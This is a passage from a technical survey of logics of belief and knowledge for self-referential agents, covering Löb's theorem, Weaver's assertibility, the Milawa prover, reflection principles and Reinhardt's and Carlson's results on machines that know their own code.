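Ahrenbach's diagnosis is right for a simpler notion of belief, which keeps only axioms K and D and necessitation, all for B, and drops the conditions that connect belief with knowledge. To show this, we can build a model in stages. At stage 0, the agent believes every sentence that would be true if it believed nothing. At each later stage, it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. The truths of each stage are consistent and closed under modus ponens, so axioms D and K hold at every stage. If φ is true from some stage onwards, Bφ is true from the next stage onwards, so necessitation only adds sentences that are also true from some stage onwards. Every theorem is therefore true from some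 stage onwards, and since no contradiction is ever true, the logic is consistent with all the fixed points that arithmetic supplies.

In this model, β switches between true and false at every stage. Axiom 4 fails for β because the agent can believe β at one stage without having believed it at the stage before. The model is less useful as a description of an agent than as a proof that the axioms are consistent, since at every stage the agent believes either φ or ¬φ for each sentence φ. Still, it shows that removing introspection can be enough to avoid inconsistency if nothing else in the logic has a similar effect.

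For knowledge, a better repair is to limit necessitation. Line 4 of Montague's argument depends on the truth axiom, so line 5 applies necessitation to something the agent may not be able to prove. If an observer asserts the truth axiom, and necessitation applies only to what the agent proves without it, the argument stops at line 4. For example, we can read K as provability in Peano arithmetic. Everything the agent knows is then true, as in the philosophical tradition Ahrenbach wants to respect, but the agent does not know this as a general principle. It can even keep positive introspection.

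### Weakening the logic

The derivations above also rely on classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false but not both. In 1975 Saul Kripke proposed a theory of truth in which some sentences are neither. At the first stage, the truth predicate classifies no sentence as true or false. "Snow is white" is true, so at the next stage "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true as well, and the process continues until it adds nothing new. The liar sentence never receives a truth value, because it could receive one only if it already had one.

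If we treat knowledge in this way, L has no truth value. A compound sentence whose parts all lack a truth value lacks one too, so KL → L is not true and Montague's argument fails at line 1. The proof of Löb's theorem also fails at its first line, ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), because this equivalence has no truth value when ψ has none and φ is false. But "if ψ, then ψ" is not true either when ψ has no truth value. An agent that allows truth-value gaps has to give up laws this basic for any sentence that might be ungrounded, and it can use the truth axiom only as a rule for inferring L from KL.

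Perlis builds on a version of Kripke's theory that keeps classical logic outside the truth predicate. This version modifies the usual principle, "φ is true if and only if φ", by changing every "it is not true that χ" inside the right-hand φ to "¬χ is true". The liar sentence then yields only the harmless conclusion that it is true if and only if its negation is. Perlis defines belief as provability and knowledge as belief in something true. Necessitation applies to belief and the truth axiom to knowledge, so no single predicate has both.

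His agent can prove that it knows "the cat is on the mat or it is not". It can also prove "β or not β", where β is equivalent to "I do not believe β". It can prove that it believes this tautology, but not that it knows it. The loss is small, though an agent that acted only on what it could prove it knew could not act on some tautologies.

Truth-value gaps do not help when belief is modelled as provability, because whether some number codes a proof of ψ has a definite answer, even if nobody can find it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, points out that adding a Kripke-style partial truth predicate cannot lift the restriction. Adding the predicate produces a new theory, and Löb's theorem applies to provability in that theory too.

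Another option is to accept both KL and ¬KL. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence, so an agent could complete Montague's five lines and keep reasoning about blocks. There has been some interest in using such logics for agents that build successors, including an April 2015 post listed on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*.

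To avoid Löb's theorem, a paraconsistent logic must weaken the conditional as well as tolerate contradictions, because the theorem's proof never derives anything from a contradiction. If a paraconsistent agent reasons with conditionals in the usual way and accepts □φ → φ for every φ, it can prove each φ directly. In Graham Priest's *Logic of Paradox*, for instance, φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ, and modus ponens is invalid because φ might be both true and false. This stops the proof at line 3, the first that depends on modus ponens.

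The loss is much greater than with Perlis's agent. If the robot believes that the striped block is on the white block or on the floor, and then sees that it is not on the white block, the robot can no longer conclude that it is on the floor. We could let the robot draw such conclusions by default and withdraw them if it finds a contradiction, but it would then need a way to tell which contradictions matter.

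The third type of logic restricts how often one may use a supposition. *Contraction* is the rule that leads from φ → (φ → χ) to φ → χ, so that two uses of φ count as one. Löb's proof needs it at line 6, which follows from these two lines:

- Line 4: □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)
- Line 5: □ψ → □□ψ

Getting from □ψ to □φ requires using □ψ twice, first in line 5 to obtain □□ψ and then in line 4. Without contraction, the agent can use each supposition only once, so the proof fails. The agent can still use a theorem any number of times.

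Ordinary planning often uses the same supposition more than once. Suppose the robot is planning what to do if the striped block is steel. Steel blocks are heavy, steel blocks are magnetic, and a block that is both heavy and magnetic needs the magnetic crane. The robot uses "it is steel" twice, once to conclude that the block is heavy and once to conclude that it is magnetic. Without contraction, it cannot derive "if the block is steel, use the crane" from these premises.

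Giving up contraction is also hard to justify for □ψ in particular. If the agent has a proof of ψ in memory, checking it once does not use it up. In arithmetic without contraction, one can usually still use an equation twice, by substituting equals for equals. If we express proof checking as an equation between computed numbers, □ψ means that some number satisfies the equation, so we can use □ψ twice as well, and line 6 still follows. Restricting contraction is therefore more promising where belief is a primitive notion with its own axioms than where belief is provability.

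### Belief that is not provability

Löb's theorem applies to predicates that meet the three conditions of Hilbert, Bernays and Löb, so a belief predicate that violates one of them might allow an agent to believe more about itself. In Perlis's everyday example, somebody might have good reason to believe "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one" without yet believing that he has one. If belief were provability, Löb's theorem would rule this out.

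Perlis calls provability predicates *static*, because they still describe the old theory after an agent has added an axiom. He wants a *dynamic* predicate, whose general laws still hold after the agent learns something. He proves that one can consistently add any set of conditionals of the form Bφ → φ or φ → Bφ, provided that no φ mentions belief. But his proof establishes necessitation only for theorems of the original theory, and so not for anything that the agent proves about its own beliefs.

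He defined full introspective accuracy as the theory proving Bφ exactly when it proves φ, and left open whether this is compatible with any such conditional where φ is not already a theorem. The model in stages shows that they are compatible when φ does not mention belief. Facts about brothers, for example, stay the same from stage to stage. The agent therefore believes at every stage that it has an elder brother if it has one, and at no stage if it doesn't, so the conditional is always true. Accuracy also holds, because φ is true from some stage onwards if and only if Bφ is. The agent can trust its beliefs about ordinary matters in this way, but only by giving up axiom 4.

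Weaver replaces provability with *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not any particular formal system contains the proof. He axiomatised this notion in 2011, in work on the concept of proof, and in 2013 applied it to difficulties that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had raised about machines that act on proofs. One difficulty arises when a machine relies on another prover. Suppose the robot may lift the striped block only after verifying a sentence C about the strength of its arm, and it asks a second computer that uses the same theory to search for a proof. When the computer reports that it has found one, the robot knows that C is provable, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer C from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

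Write Aφ for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms are:

- A conjunction is assertible if and only if both parts are, and a disjunction if and only if at least one part is.
- A statement about all numbers is assertible if and only if each of its instances is. If some instance of φ(n) is assertible, so is "there is an n such that φ(n)".
- If φ → χ and φ are assertible, so is χ.
- *Capture*: φ → Aφ.

He leaves out the converse of capture, Aφ → φ, which he calls *release*. Accepting it would mean affirming that all justifications are valid, including any that relied on release itself, which he regards as circular.

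Capture looks like the formula φ → Bφ, which would make an agent believe every truth. Weaver can accept it because he uses *intuitionistic* logic, in which asserting φ amounts to having a proof of it. If one has a proof and can recognise it as a proof, one can show that φ is assertible. Intuitionistic logic does not assume "φ or not φ" or allow one to infer φ from ¬¬φ, but Weaver keeps "φ or not φ" for purely arithmetical sentences, so the agent loses no ordinary arithmetic.

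To turn an arithmetical theory S into a self-verifying one, he adds these axioms, along with a further axiom that all the others are assertible. The resulting system proves, as a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible:

1. Every axiom is assertible. The last axiom covers all the others, and capture covers the last axiom itself.
2. If the premises of a step of modus ponens are assertible, so is the conclusion.
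3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is assertible.

The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each number n, it can prove that it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n does not code such a proof, a calculation will confirm this, and if it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and so is the statement about all n, which expresses consistency.

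The agent cannot take the last step from "my consistency is assertible" to "I am consistent", because this needs release. Gödel's second theorem still applies, and the system does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. It even refutes the claim that no falsehood is assertible. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬AL:

1. Suppose L. Then ¬AL, but capture gives AL. So ¬L.
2. By capture, ¬L is assertible. If L were assertible too, ⊥ would be assertible. So AL → A⊥.
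3. Since L is equivalent to ¬AL, step 1 also gives ¬¬AL.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give ¬¬A⊥.

In classical logic this would mean that a contradiction is assertible, but in intuitionistic logic it means only that assuming ¬A⊥ leads to a contradiction. Weaver proves that A⊥ itself is not a theorem if S is sound. The result is still a strange one for an agent to prove about its own standard of justification, and it makes "all my theorems are assertible" much weaker than "all my theorems are true".

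Weaver makes assertibility useful by changing when the agent may act. Under his *box rule*, if φ permits an action, then so does Aφ. When the second computer reports its proof, the robot infers that C is assertible and lifts the block without checking the proof. The robot may also act if it has proved only "C is true or C is provable", because C is assertible in either case, although the robot might not be able to prove C. Weaver needs more than this rule to handle a successor that acts on its own judgement.

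The box rule makes the agent behave as if release were true, without having to believe it. If S is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible, so the rule never leads the agent to act on one. The consistency of S does not guarantee this. Weaver's example is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Extended with his axioms, this theory proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, and therefore that 0 = 1 is assertible. Because 0 = 1 implies every sentence, the theory also proves that every sentence is assertible, including C. An agent that acted only on its theorems would have false beliefs about proofs but could still reason sensibly about the strength of its arm. Under the box rule, the false axiom would permit it to lift any block.

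## Adding axioms about one's own theory

Weaver's box rule changes what an agent may do with its proofs. An agent that can edit its theory has the more direct option of adding what it could not prove. Adding a rule that only shortens existing proofs yields no new theorems, while adding an axiom stating that the old theory is consistent yields many. Adding an axiom stating that the new theory, including that axiom, is consistent makes the new theory inconsistent.

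### Installing a faster proof checker

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a program that extends itself without becoming able to prove any new theorems. It starts with a proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs built from the most primitive steps of its logic. Each of the ten later checkers accepts new kinds of step. Level 2 adds rules of propositional logic, and Level 11 is close to a full theorem prover.

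Before Milawa installs a new checker, the user must prove the checker's *fidelity*, meaning that whenever it accepts a proof of φ, a Level 1 proof of φ exists. The current checker verifies this fidelity proof, so Level 1 verifies the one for Level 2, Level 2 verifies the one for Level 3, and so on. Fidelity is always defined relative to Level 1, so small departures cannot add up over many changes.

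Suppose the Blocks World robot knows enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. It needed four applications of modus ponens to get from "the striped block is steel" to "it is not on the white block". A new checker might accept any such chain of conditionals as a single step. The robot can prove by induction on the chain's length that this checker is faithful, since each extra conditional adds one application of modus ponens. With the new checker, the robot reaches the conclusion in one step, but it still believes only what it could have derived before. It never has to write out the long proof because, as Moore explains in *Milawa*, it is enough to have proved that one exists.

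Löb's theorem does not prevent this. Fidelity has the form "if the new checker accepts φ, then □φ", where □ stands for provability at Level 1. Both the condition and the conclusion are about proofs, whereas Löb's theorem restricts □φ → φ, which infers φ itself from its provability. Milawa does not need that conditional, because once it has installed the new checker, it records whatever the checker accepts as a theorem. The program moves from "φ is provable" to φ, but its theory does not include the claim that this step is valid.

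This is safe only if the theory's theorems about what it can prove are true. The theory that made the box rule unsafe, Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, does not meet this condition. It proves that every sentence has a proof, so it proves the fidelity of any checker, including one that accepts everything. An agent that followed Milawa's procedure with this theory could install that checker and come to believe that 0 = 1.

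The assurance that Milawa is not in this position has to come from outside its own logic. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) used another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700 lines of code at its core follow that logic. They also proved that the 8,200 lines of machine code underneath run the core correctly. So no series of new checkers can lead Milawa to prove "true equals false". Gödel's second theorem implies that Milawa's own logic, if consistent, could not have proved this.

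Davis compares having a prover verify its own fidelity with asking someone, "Do you ever lie?" *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in the prover may be what allows it to prove that it has none. Davis used Level 11 to find the proofs of fidelity, then had a program translate them into proofs that the lower levels could check, so anyone who trusts Level 1 does not also have to trust Level 11.

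A proof of this kind also covers only the parts of a system that it models. According to *Metamath Zero* (2019), John Harrison verified a model of the core of his prover HOL Light in 2006, but not the programming language it was written in. That language let programmers alter stored text in place, which could make the prover unsound. An agent that routinely rewrites its own memory is especially vulnerable to gaps like this.

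### A ladder of consistency statements

To gain theorems, an agent has to add an axiom. Write Con(T) for ¬□_T ⊥, the statement that T is consistent. As Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, recounts, Alan Turing thought that anyone who endorses the axioms of T has a principled way to extend them, which is to add Con(T). The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so one can repeat the step. If T₀ is sound, the result is a ladder of ever stronger sound theories:

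| Theory | What it adds | Theories on the ladder it proves consistent | Its own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | Nothing | None | Not provable |
| T₁ | Con(T₀) | T₀ | Not provable |
| T₂ | Con(T₁) | T₀ and T₁ | Not provable |
| T_ω | All the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂, … | Each of T₀, T₁, T₂, …, one at a time | Not provable |
| T_ω+1 | Con(T_ω) | T_ω and everything below it | Not provable |

T_ω proves Con(T_n) for each n, but not the single statement that every T_n is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction in T_ω would use only finitely many axioms, so it would also be a proof in some T_n. The statement that every T_n is consistent is therefore equivalent to Con(T_ω), which T_ω cannot prove.

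The new axioms also help with questions that aren't about consistency. Suppose T₀ proves a universal statement whose cases a program can check one by one, such as "the arm's control program never orders a lift above the limit". If the statement were false, T₀ could verify a counterexample by calculation, and would then prove both the statement and its negation. T₁ can formalize this argument and has Con(T₀) as an axiom, so it proves that any such statement is true if T₀ proves it. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (Freund, 2017) proves the corresponding fact for every rung of a ladder that starts from a weaker arithmetic.

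A consistent starting theory may not be enough. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic with the same false axiom, adding Con(T₀) produces a contradiction. No search for a contradiction in T₀ alone could find this fault, because T₀ is consistent.

### Reflection principles

Con(T₀) does not let an agent trust everything T₀ proves, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements of the form "there is a number such that …". For that, the agent needs a *reflection principle*, which states that what T₀ proves is true. Logicians use two main versions. Cordón-Franco, Fernández-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*, define them as follows:

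- *Local reflection* contains □φ → φ for every sentence φ.
- *Uniform reflection* contains "for every number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for every formula φ(x).

In both, □ and "proves" refer to T₀, while the principle is an axiom of the new theory, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Local reflection includes Con(T₀) as the case where φ is ⊥.

To see why uniform reflection is stronger, suppose the robot knows that, for each n, T₀ proves that a tower is stable after n moves. With local reflection, the robot can conclude in separate sentences that the tower is stable after one move, after two moves, and so on. Uniform reflection lets it conclude in a single sentence that the tower is stable after any number of moves, even if T₀ cannot prove this general statement.

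The extra strength can be considerable. *Primitive recursive arithmetic*, or PRA, is a weak theory that many logicians take to capture reasoning about finite objects only. Its induction principle covers only properties that simple programs can check. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that adding uniform reflection for PRA to PRA gives exactly Peano arithmetic. One half of this is easy to see, because reflection yields induction for any property φ:

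1. Let ψ(n) be "if φ(0) is true, and φ(x + 1) is true whenever φ(x) is, then φ(n) is true".
2. For each n, PRA proves ψ(n) by going from φ(0) to φ(1) and onwards until it reaches φ(n). PRA can also verify that this method works for every n.
3. By uniform reflection, ψ(n) is true for every n, which is the principle of induction for φ.

An agent that adds this principle gains a new method of proof, though it may think it has only expressed confidence in its old theory.

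### Choosing a notation

To go beyond T_ω we need *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later by ω · 2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one after the whole sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …. A theory of arithmetic cannot refer to ordinals directly, so we use an *ordinal notation*, which codes them as numbers so that a program can tell which of two ordinals comes first.

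The choice of notation matters from ω + 1 onwards. Writing Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic requires specifying a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and many different programs list the same axioms. Turing proved that, for any true universal statement, there is a notation for ω + 1 under which the theory at that rung proves it. An agent could therefore prove any such statement just past the finite rungs if it had the right notation for that statement.

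A simplified version of the trick uses Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program lists the axioms of T_ω and tests another even number after each one. If it finds a counterexample, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. If the conjecture is true, this never happens, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω. But Peano arithmetic can prove from the program's code that if the conjecture were false, the listed theory would be inconsistent. Adding the axiom that this theory is consistent therefore makes Goldbach's conjecture provable.

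The agent learns nothing from this derivation. To know that the program lists T_ω, and not T_ω with 0 = 1 added, it would already have to know that the conjecture is true. Turing's proof of his completeness theorem builds a similar test into its notation. Walsh notes that the proof does not use the consistency statements added at earlier stages, and quotes Turing's judgment that the theorem "is of no value".

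If a self-modifying agent replaces the program that lists its axioms, the new program may list the same axioms and still change the meaning of "my theory is consistent". If the agent approves the replacement because the lists are identical, and then adds the new consistency statement as an axiom, it may have assumed a substantial theorem without noticing.

Solomon Feferman extended Turing's work by iterating uniform reflection instead of consistency. He proved that, with suitable notations, this yields every true sentence of arithmetic. Consistency statements cannot achieve this, because they are all universal statements, and even all the true universal statements together leave some truths unprovable. As with Turing's result, no program can choose the right notations, because it could then list every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

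With standard notations, the results are more modest but more informative. Freund gives a new proof of Ulf Schmerl's theorem that iterating consistency over PRA through all the ordinals below ε₀ proves exactly the same universal statements as Peano arithmetic. Adding uniform reflection to PRA once therefore proves the same universal statements as adding consistency ε₀ times. However, Walsh reports that nobody has a precise definition of a standard, or "natural", notation, though logicians easily recognise the artificial ones.

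### An axiom that covers itself

An agent might hope to avoid the climb by adding one axiom that asserts the consistency of the theory it will have afterwards. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence, but adding it to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic is fatal:

1. There is a sentence C for which T proves C ↔ Con(T + C).
2. The theory T + C proves C, because C is one of its axioms. It therefore proves Con(T + C), which is its own consistency.
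3. By Gödel's second theorem, T + C is inconsistent.

This holds no matter how reliable T is. Adding C leads to a contradiction, so T proves ¬C. A reflection principle that covers itself also fails, because it implies a consistency statement that covers itself.

A programmer who knows no logic could make this mistake by adding the sentence "the axioms in this file are consistent" to the file where a robot keeps its axioms. The sentence may well have been true of the old axioms, but once it is in the file, it also applies to itself. If the robot also has a correct description of the file among its axioms, its theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. A safe version has to name a fixed list of axioms. It doesn't cover axioms added later, so the agent has to add another consistency statement to cover those.

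### Implicit commitment

An agent that accepts T may also be committed to accepting reflection for T. Feferman thought that accepting a theory brings implicit commitments that the theory cannot prove. Cordón-Franco and colleagues similarly write that one can regard accepting reflection for T as natural once one has accepted T. Refusing to accept even Con(T) seems odd, because the agent would act on each theorem of T while leaving open whether T proves 0 = 1.

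Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection from two weaker-looking conditions on what accepting a theory commits one to:

- *Invariance*: if a fast program can convert every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T, and a very weak theory can verify this, then accepting T brings all the commitments of accepting T′.
- *Reflection*: if a very weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to "φ(n) for every n".

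Their argument has four steps:

1. As before, T can vouch for each of its proofs separately: for any formula φ(x) and any numbers n and m, it proves "if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m)".
2. Let T′ be T with all these sentences added as axioms. T′ has the same theorems as T, and a fast program can convert its proofs into proofs in T.
3. By the Reflection condition, accepting T′ commits one to the general statement that covers all n and m, which is uniform reflection for φ.
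4. By Invariance, accepting T already commits one to it.

The Invariance and Reflection conditions force new commitments only in combination. An agent with no commitments beyond T can satisfy Invariance. Reflection alone adds no theorems to a theory whose axioms all come from one template, as the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic do.

A critic can object to step 3 because the axioms added in step 2 do not come from a template of this kind. Each of them both uses φ and refers to φ's code. The critic could accept the Reflection condition for template axioms, where it adds no theorems, and reject it for T′. Defenders would then have to explain why the condition should also apply where it adds new content. Their best reason is probably still that it is odd to doubt one's own theory.

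The result about PRA strengthens the critic's case. A mathematician might accept PRA because she trusts only reasoning about finite objects. If accepting PRA commits her to uniform reflection, she is committed to all of Peano arithmetic, including the inductions she deliberately avoided. She can reply that she accepts each theorem of PRA once she has proved it, but has never formed a view about PRA as a whole.

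Whether an agent is committed to the reflection principle seems to depend on why it accepts its theory. If it believes that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, it already has grounds to accept the principle, and refusing would be unreasonable. A robot that received its axioms in a software update and has found them useful so far lacks these grounds. If it added the principle, it would be trusting the supplier of the update more than its experience supports.

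An agent that does accept the commitment faces it again for the resulting stronger theory. Łełyk and Nicolai extend their account to such repetitions along the ordinals. Feferman allowed an ordinal notation to be used only after an earlier theory in the sequence had proved that it is well-ordered, meaning that it contains no infinite descent. This restriction is meant to block tricks like Turing's, which hide a statement in the notation, because recognising that such a notation is well-ordered would require knowing that the hidden statement is true.

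### Branching on an undecided lemma

The ladder always adds a statement about the theory, which may have no bearing on the question the agent was trying to answer. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj et al., October 2026) instead proposes choosing new axioms based on a failed attempt to prove or refute a sentence x. Such an attempt often reduces x to several subgoals, so that T proves how the truth of x depends on theirs. The agent picks an unsettled subgoal b and constructs two possible successors, one with b as an axiom and one with ¬b. Both keep a record of the failed attempt.

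If T can neither prove nor refute x, the same must be true of at least one subgoal, because settling all of them would settle x. For that subgoal, both successors are consistent. But the agent cannot tell which subgoals are undecidable and which it has just not settled yet. If T proves b, adding b only saves time, while adding ¬b produces an inconsistent successor. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure can tell these cases apart in advance. They suggest pursuing several successors in parallel and discarding those that turn out to be inconsistent.

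This improves on the ladder in that the new axiom bears directly on the question where the agent got stuck, but the agent has no reason to prefer b to ¬b. With the ladder, by contrast, an agent that believes T is sound has a reason to add Con(T) and reject ¬Con(T), although either could be added consistently. Under the proposal, a successor is admissible if it is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and can describe its predecessor's proofs, even if some of its axioms are false.

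Exploring both branches makes more sense in set theory. The standard axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and set theorists study rival extensions of those axioms. But Walsh quotes John Steel's observation that even in set theory, the natural ways of strengthening the axioms do not lead to conflicting conclusions about arithmetic.

Discarding inconsistent successors is not enough for arithmetic, because a consistent successor can still have false beliefs. Suppose T can neither prove nor refute that the control program for the robot's arm ever enters a certain fault state. Then the program never enters that state, because if it did, T could prove this by following the program up to that point. Yet the successor that assumes the fault will occur is consistent, so it is never discarded. A robot that adopts this successor will expect a fault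 that never occurs, and it may refuse to lift anything until the fault has passed.

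## Agents that know their own code

A robot that can read its own memory has a copy of the program that produces its beliefs. A truthful agent can know either exactly which program it is or that everything it knows is true, but it cannot know both if it also knows basic arithmetic.

This result grew out of a debate about human minds. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, traces the debate to Gödel, who concluded that either no machine produces exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind can produce, or some mathematical truths are beyond that mind. John Lucas and Roger Penrose went further, arguing that no machine could match the mind. William Reinhardt made the dispute more precise by asking what a mind that is a machine could know about itself. His model applies to an artificial agent at least as well as to a person.

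### A machine that knows arithmetic

Suppose we number all programs, and let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists. Sentences have code numbers, so a program can also list sentences. A *knowing machine* is an agent that knows exactly the sentences that some program e lists, and e is its *index*.

The agent's language is the language of Peano arithmetic plus the operator K. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) uses a standard set of axioms called *epistemic arithmetic*. The agent's knowledge satisfies axioms K, T (truth) and 4 (positive introspection), and the agent knows this. It also knows every logically valid sentence and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, including induction for properties that mention K.

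*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) sets out three theses that Reinhardt distinguished. In the table, "K = W_e" means that program e lists exactly what the agent knows.

| Thesis | Formula | In plain words | Can the agent also know that it is truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = W_e) | The agent is a machine | Yes |
| Strong | K∃e (K = W_e) | The agent knows that it is some machine | Yes (Carlson) |
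| Super strong | ∃e K(K = W_e) | There is a particular machine that the agent knows itself to be | No (Reinhardt) |

The formal versions have a separate axiom for each formula φ(x), because the agent's language cannot describe all its knowledge in one sentence. The super strong thesis becomes *Reinhardt's schema*:

∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

For example, let φ(x) be "program x runs forever". An agent that knows its own code can work out a program that lists exactly those programs the agent knows to run forever.

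### Why the agent cannot know both

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* gives a short proof of Reinhardt's theorem. Suppose a truthful agent knows it is program e, so it knows Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e for every sentence φ. Suppose it also knows that it is truthful, so it knows Kφ → φ for every φ.

By the diagonal lemma, some sentence L is provably equivalent to "program e does not list L". Since the agent is program e, L is equivalent to ¬KL, the fixed point in Montague's argument about knowledge predicates. As in that argument, L follows from the truth axiom. The derivation uses only arithmetic, the agent's index and the agent's truthfulness. The agent knows all of these, so it also knows L, which contradicts ¬KL.

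Montague's argument does not normally apply to operators such as K, because the diagonal lemma gives fixed points only for formulas about numbers. This reason no longer holds for an agent that learns its own index, because the agent can translate Kφ into a statement about numbers.

Only the last step, in which the agent comes to know L, requires it to know that it is truthful. Reinhardt's original version also needed this assumption, but as part of a general requirement that the agent know its own axioms. Once we state the assumption separately, we can drop it while keeping the agent's knowledge of its code.

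### Knowing that one is truthful

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* also constructs a machine that knows it is truthful. The construction starts with axioms that include Kφ → φ, and counts a sentence as known if it follows from the axioms and is true. With this reading of K, we can verify the axioms one by one. Everything that follows from them is then true, so the machine knows exactly what follows from the axioms, and a program can list it. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the machine knows of no arithmetical formula equivalent to K.

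Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that it is *some* program. The short construction does not easily extend to this case. To verify the new axiom, we would need a program that lists the sentences that both follow from the axioms and are true. No program can test for truth in general, and we can drop the requirement that the sentences be true only after showing that all the axioms, including the new one, are true.

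We could instead count a sentence as known whenever it follows from the axioms. Some program then lists everything the machine knows, but it becomes hard to show that all of it is true. Even verifying K(1 = 0) → 1 = 0 requires knowing that the whole theory, which includes that sentence, is consistent.

Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000 by *stratifying* knowledge, which means splitting K into levels:

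1. Replace K with operators K^α, where α is an ordinal. K^αφ means that φ follows from the axioms whose superscripts are all below α. Inside K^α, only smaller superscripts may occur, so positive introspection becomes K^αφ → K^βK^αφ, where β is larger than α.
2. Show that the axioms are true, starting with the lowest superscripts. K^αφ → φ concerns only what follows from axioms with superscripts below α. If those axioms are true, so are their consequences, and K^αφ → φ is true as well.
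3. Erase the superscripts. This is legitimate because the levels *collapse* at ε₀, ε₀ · 2, ε₀ · 3 and so on. For example, K^(ε₀) and K^(ε₀ · 2) agree about every sentence whose superscripts are below ε₀.

The collapse happens because a proof uses only finitely many superscripts. We can move any that are too high down to unused ordinals without changing the conclusion. The result is still a proof because the axioms come in matching versions at the different levels. Carlson had to preserve more than the order of the superscripts when he moved them, which required deep results about the structure of the ordinals.

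At each level, the machine trusts only the levels below, much as each theory on the ladder of consistency statements proves the consistency only of earlier ones. But the superscripts appear only in Carlson's proof, not in the machine's own language, where it knows that whatever it knows is true, without any division into levels.

In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2018) proves a weaker version by simpler means. His levels collapse at multiples of ω, and he needs ordinals only up to ω · ω, whereas Carlson used ordinals up to ε₀ · ω. The weaker version drops the introspection axiom. The machine's knowledge is still closed under modus ponens, but the machine need not know this when the premise φ nests K more deeply than the conclusion ψ.

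### Knowing exactly which program one is

Alexander's other machine knows its index but not that it is truthful. The difficulty in building it is that the index must appear in the axioms, while the axioms determine the index:

1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms that contains arithmetic, the principles of knowledge other than truthfulness, and the claim "I am program n". Add that the agent knows all of these.
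2. A program can convert n into f(n), the index of a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. For most n, the claim "I am program n" is false, because program n does something unrelated.
3. By Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem*, there is some n for which programs n and f(n) list the same set. For this n, the claim is true.

The recursion theorem produces a program that can use its own index, much as the diagonal lemma produces a sentence that refers to itself. Alexander then shows that all the machine's axioms are true. The proof is not circular, because the machine's truthfulness is not one of the axioms. Everything the machine knows is therefore true, but it doesn't know this. Since it can translate K into arithmetic, Löb's theorem applies, and the machine knows Kφ → φ only if it knows φ.

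### When the code changes

Alexander remarks in *Self-referential theories* (2020) that an axiom containing a theory's index cannot stay true if that theory changes. The remark explains a step in a proof, but it also has consequences for agents that rewrite themselves, though he does not apply it to them.

Suppose the Blocks World robot's language covers both blocks and arithmetic, and the robot knows that it is program e. If it installs a faster prover that lists the same sentences, "K = W_e" remains true, because it depends only on which sentences the program lists. An axiom recording the program's exact text would become false.

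Suppose the robot sees the striped block on the white one, and adds On(striped, white) as an axiom without changing its self-description. The robot then knows this sentence, and knows that it does, so it concludes that program e lists the sentence. That is false, because program e is the old program. The mistake need not lead to a contradiction, because, as with Smullyan's cheque, no finite number of failed checks refutes the belief that program e will eventually list the sentence.

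Adding a consistency statement is worse. Let T be the theory whose theorems program e lists, and suppose the robot adds Con(T) but keeps the old self-description:

1. The robot knows Con(T), so it concludes that program e lists Con(T).
2. T therefore proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, which the robot can prove, T is inconsistent. This contradicts Con(T).

Con(T) is true, and adding it would have been safe if the robot had not also believed that it was still program e. The robot must therefore replace its self-description and its axioms in the same step, because changing one first would make the self-description false until the other changed. The proof of the recursion theorem gives a way to compute the right index from the new axioms, so the robot can prepare both before it switches.

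Carlson's machine has no index to update. Alexander shows that the claim "some program lists what I know" stays true after adding any set of axioms that a program can list. But the claim "whatever I know is true" also automatically covers anything an update adds. If a faulty update adds a false axiom, the machine will treat it as something it knows to be true.

### Ranking agents by the ordinals they recognise

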